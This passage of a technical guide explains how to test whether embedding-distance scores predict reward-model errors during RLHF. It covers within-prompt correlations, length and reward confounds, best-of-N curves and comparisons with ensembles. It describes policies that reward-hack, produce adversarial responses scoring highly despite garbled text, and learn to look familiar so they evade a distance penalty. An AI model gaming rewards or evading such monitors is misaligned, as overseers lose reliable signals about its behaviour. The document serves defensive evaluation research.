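| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 |
| B | 11, 12, 13 | 5, 6, 5 | 0 |

Over all six responses, the correlation between distance and error is 0.96. Within each prompt it is zero, so the score does not help in choosing among the responses to either prompt. The overall correlation is high only because prompt B has larger distances and errors than prompt A.

The same numbers illustrate the same problem in a training run if A and B are two checkpoints instead of two prompts. The later checkpoint has larger distances and errors, but within each checkpoint the distance doesn't show which responses the reward model overrates.

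The difference between the prompts' average errors may be meaningless because, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* points out, preference data don't fix the level of the rewards on each prompt. Subtracting 4 from every reward on prompt B would reduce B's errors to 1, 2 and 1. The overall correlation would then fall to zero, although the reward model would make the same choices. Comparisons within a prompt avoid this ambiguity.

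### The test in order

1. Set aside 500 prompts that played no part in training the reward model or policy, or in building the reference set. Train a policy without a distance penalty and save ten checkpoints, starting with the SFT model. Generate four responses to each prompt from each checkpoint, which makes 20,000 responses.
2. Score every response with the reward model and the gold model, put the rewards on a common scale, and subtract the gold reward from the reward model's. A positive error means that the reward model overrates the response.
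3. Compute the distances with the network, layer and reference set already fixed. Choosing them on these responses would make the result look too good.
4. For each prompt, subtract the average distance and average error of its 40 responses, then correlate the remainders over all prompts. This shows whether the score follows errors as the policy drifts.
5. Repeat step 4 within each group of four responses from one checkpoint. This is the comparison that matters most for a penalty in GRPO, which compares responses from the current policy.
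6. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts, since responses to one prompt are not independent.

With 500 groups of four, the standard error of the correlation at one checkpoint is about 0.026, so even a correlation of 0.1 would stand out from zero. It would not be very useful, though. If distances and errors are Gaussian with correlation ρ, the more distant of two responses is the more overrated one with probability

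½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

This gives 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5. The slope of a within-prompt regression of error on distance also gives a starting value for γ, the penalty strength. If error rises by 0.2 per unit of distance, subtracting 0.2 · D is the best linear correction on these responses.

The developer should test whether the distance score predicts the size of the error as well as its signed value. Suppose two distant responses have errors of +3 and −3. An alarm should flag both, but a penalty would correct the first reward and make the second worse. A score that predicts only the size of errors is suitable for alarms and for choosing what to label, but not for a penalty.

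The result also depends on which responses the test includes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same gold labels with different random seeds, then measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold reward. On responses from the SFT model, the correlation was −0.05. They then trained a policy to write responses that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored poorly, and on those the correlation was −0.70. The first model gave similar rewards to both sets of responses, so a low gold reward meant a large error.

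Some of the stronger correlation comes from the search, which selected for low scores from a model that had learned from the gold labels. Even so, a developer who tests a distance score only on SFT responses could reject one that works on badly hacked responses. The responses produced by this kind of attack also make a good extra test set. Attacks on widely used reward models produced highly rated responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle, which a distance score should flag.

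### Length, reward and training step

Response length is the most likely hidden cause of a good result. Policies often learn to write longer answers, reward models often overrate them, and pooled embeddings change with length. Suppose that, within prompts, distance has a correlation of 0.7 with length and error has a correlation of 0.6 with length. Distance and error would then have a correlation of 0.42 even if they had no other connection. The partial correlation removes this indirect effect:

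(ρ_DE − ρ_DL ρ_EL) / √( (1 − ρ_DL²)(1 − ρ_EL²) ),

where D is distance, E is error and L is length. With these numbers it is zero. A simple way to check is to replace the distance with the number of tokens and run the whole test again. *U-Space* (2026), which looks for signs of reward hacking in a model's internal vectors, reports this baseline next to its own results. If the token count predicts errors equally well, the developer can use a length penalty and save the trouble of computing distances.

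The gold model may have its own length bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied a similar problem in question answering. They tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of judging whether an answer was correct. When they judged answers by word overlap or embedding similarity to a reference answer, length alone was competitive with the real uncertainty measures, but it came last when a language model judged the answers.

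They also prove that a bias shared by the uncertainty measure and the correctness measure shifts the AUROC systematically, and that more data doesn't remove the shift. In a reward-model test, if the gold model underrated long answers, the reward model would seem to overrate them. Any score that grows with length would then appear to predict errors. Human judgments of answer pairs that differ in length can reveal such a bias.

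The reward itself is another baseline. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for high rewards also selects for errors, even when the responses are familiar. Suppose the reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response with a reward of 2 then has an expected true reward of only 1, and the expected error is half the reward at any distance. The developer already knows the reward, so a distance score is worth adding only if it predicts error better than the reward does alone. A regression of error on distance, length and reward, with a separate constant for each prompt and checkpoint, accounts for all of these alternatives at once.

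### Further checks

The developer should also shift prompts and responses separately, as LeVine and colleagues did with translation. One set of test items can combine new prompts with SFT responses, and another familiar prompts with responses from the trained policy. For new prompts, the natural measure of error is how often the reward model misranks a pair of responses, because the overall level of its rewards is arbitrary.

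Repeating the test with a neighbouring layer and another reference set shows how fragile the result is. If the correlation disappears one layer away, the original layer may have worked by chance. Testing an irrelevant reference set, such as news articles, also helps. If distance from news articles predicts errors as well as distance from the preference dataset, the score probably reflects a general property such as length, not a lack of labels.

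The last check is to plot the gold reward against N in best-of-N selection. The developer doesn't have to generate a new group for each N. If M candidates are sorted from the lowest to the highest selection score, the i-th candidate wins a random group of N with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four candidates and N = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying them by the candidates' gold rewards and adding gives the expected gold reward. The plot needs separate curves for the reward alone, the reward with the penalty, and the penalty alone. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the penalty alone often did best, which a plot without that curve would have hidden.

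The test should cover a wide range of N in best-of-N sampling, because the gold reward can fall slowly after its peak. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at N = 19, where the KL divergence is about 2, the gold reward will have lost 7% of its gain by N = 64 and will not return to its starting level until about N = 8,100.

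Large values of N take a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, even with a policy of only 1.4 billion parameters. Using fewer prompts is a better way to save compute than stopping at a small N.

The table lists the main ways a distance score can fail and how each appears in these tests.

| Failure | How it shows |
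|---|---|
| The score measures the topic | The overall correlation is high, but the within-prompt correlation is near zero |
| Distance and error only rise together over time | The correlation disappears within each checkpoint |
| The score measures length | The token count predicts errors equally well |
| The score penalises harmless novelty | Many distant responses have small errors, and the penalty lowers the gold reward even at small N |
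| The embedding merges good and hacked responses | Some responses with small distances have large errors, and another network's distance separates them |
| The chat templates don't match | Held-out reference examples look distant when they pass through the code that scores new responses |
| The gold model shares the reward model's mistake | Both rewards rise, but people don't prefer the new responses |
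| The policy has learned to look familiar | The penalised distance falls while the error and a second distance rise |

To test for the last failure, the developer has to train another policy with the penalty switched on. The developer also has to do this for any score that passes the other tests, because those tests use responses from a policy that was not penalized for large distances.

### Distance scores against ensembles

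An ensemble is the obvious alternative to a distance score. Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with each, using the same prompts and judges as in their other AdvPO comparisons. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named. LoRA, in the last row, trains a small set of added weights for each ensemble member instead of a whole network.

| Comparison | HH | TL;DR |
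|---|---|---|
| AdvPO's score as a separate penalty on each response, against three 3B models | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO against three 3B models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO against five LoRA models | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because both methods penalise each response separately. The distance score won clearly on TL;DR, but its lead on HH was 79 wins to 62 losses, which could be due to chance. These comparisons left out the ensemble of three 7B models, so they show that a distance score can beat an ensemble of similar total size, but don't show whether it can beat one with equally capable members.

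*RewardUQ* compares more methods, but only on fixed pairs of responses. Its Bayesian linear head, which is close to a distance score, usually beat the ensembles, but the ranking changed with the starting model. With embeddings from a general Qwen 3 model, the linear head and the ensemble of small networks did worse than an ensemble of LoRA models and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The latter two also train the language model, so they depend less on the quality of the original embeddings.

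The benchmark's main measure, which rewards confident correct rankings, doesn't isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. A ranking counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Even if every interval had the same width, pairs with a large reward difference would count as confident, and the reward model usually ranks those pairs correctly. A baseline with equal-width intervals would show how much the estimates add, but the comparison's four methods don't include one.

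*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* provides better evidence that distance can predict mistakes. Its preference model takes both responses as input together and computes an uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from the training data. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model also improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. But both benchmarks mix several kinds of task, so part of the relationship may arise because some kinds are harder than others. The experiments didn't compare the score with an ensemble.

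Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range for each reward instead of using a distance score, and they set the width of the range with held-out data. Their guarantee that the range usually contains the true reward assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Policy drift violates this assumption, so the width needs the same within-prompt test as a distance score.

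*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) treats hack detection as a search for outliers in groups of attempts at programming tasks, and varies the share of honest attempts in each group. It tests language models as detectors, but the same design would suit a distance score, especially one that compares responses with each other. A score of that kind should fail once most of the attempts in a group are hacks.

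Ensembles and distance scores also miss different errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all members share. Reward models trained on the same data may all overrate a kind of response missing from that data, and a distance score could still flag it. But an ensemble may disagree about a response close to the training data because the labels there conflict. A developer who can train an ensemble should add its disagreement to the within-prompt regression and check whether distance still improves the prediction.
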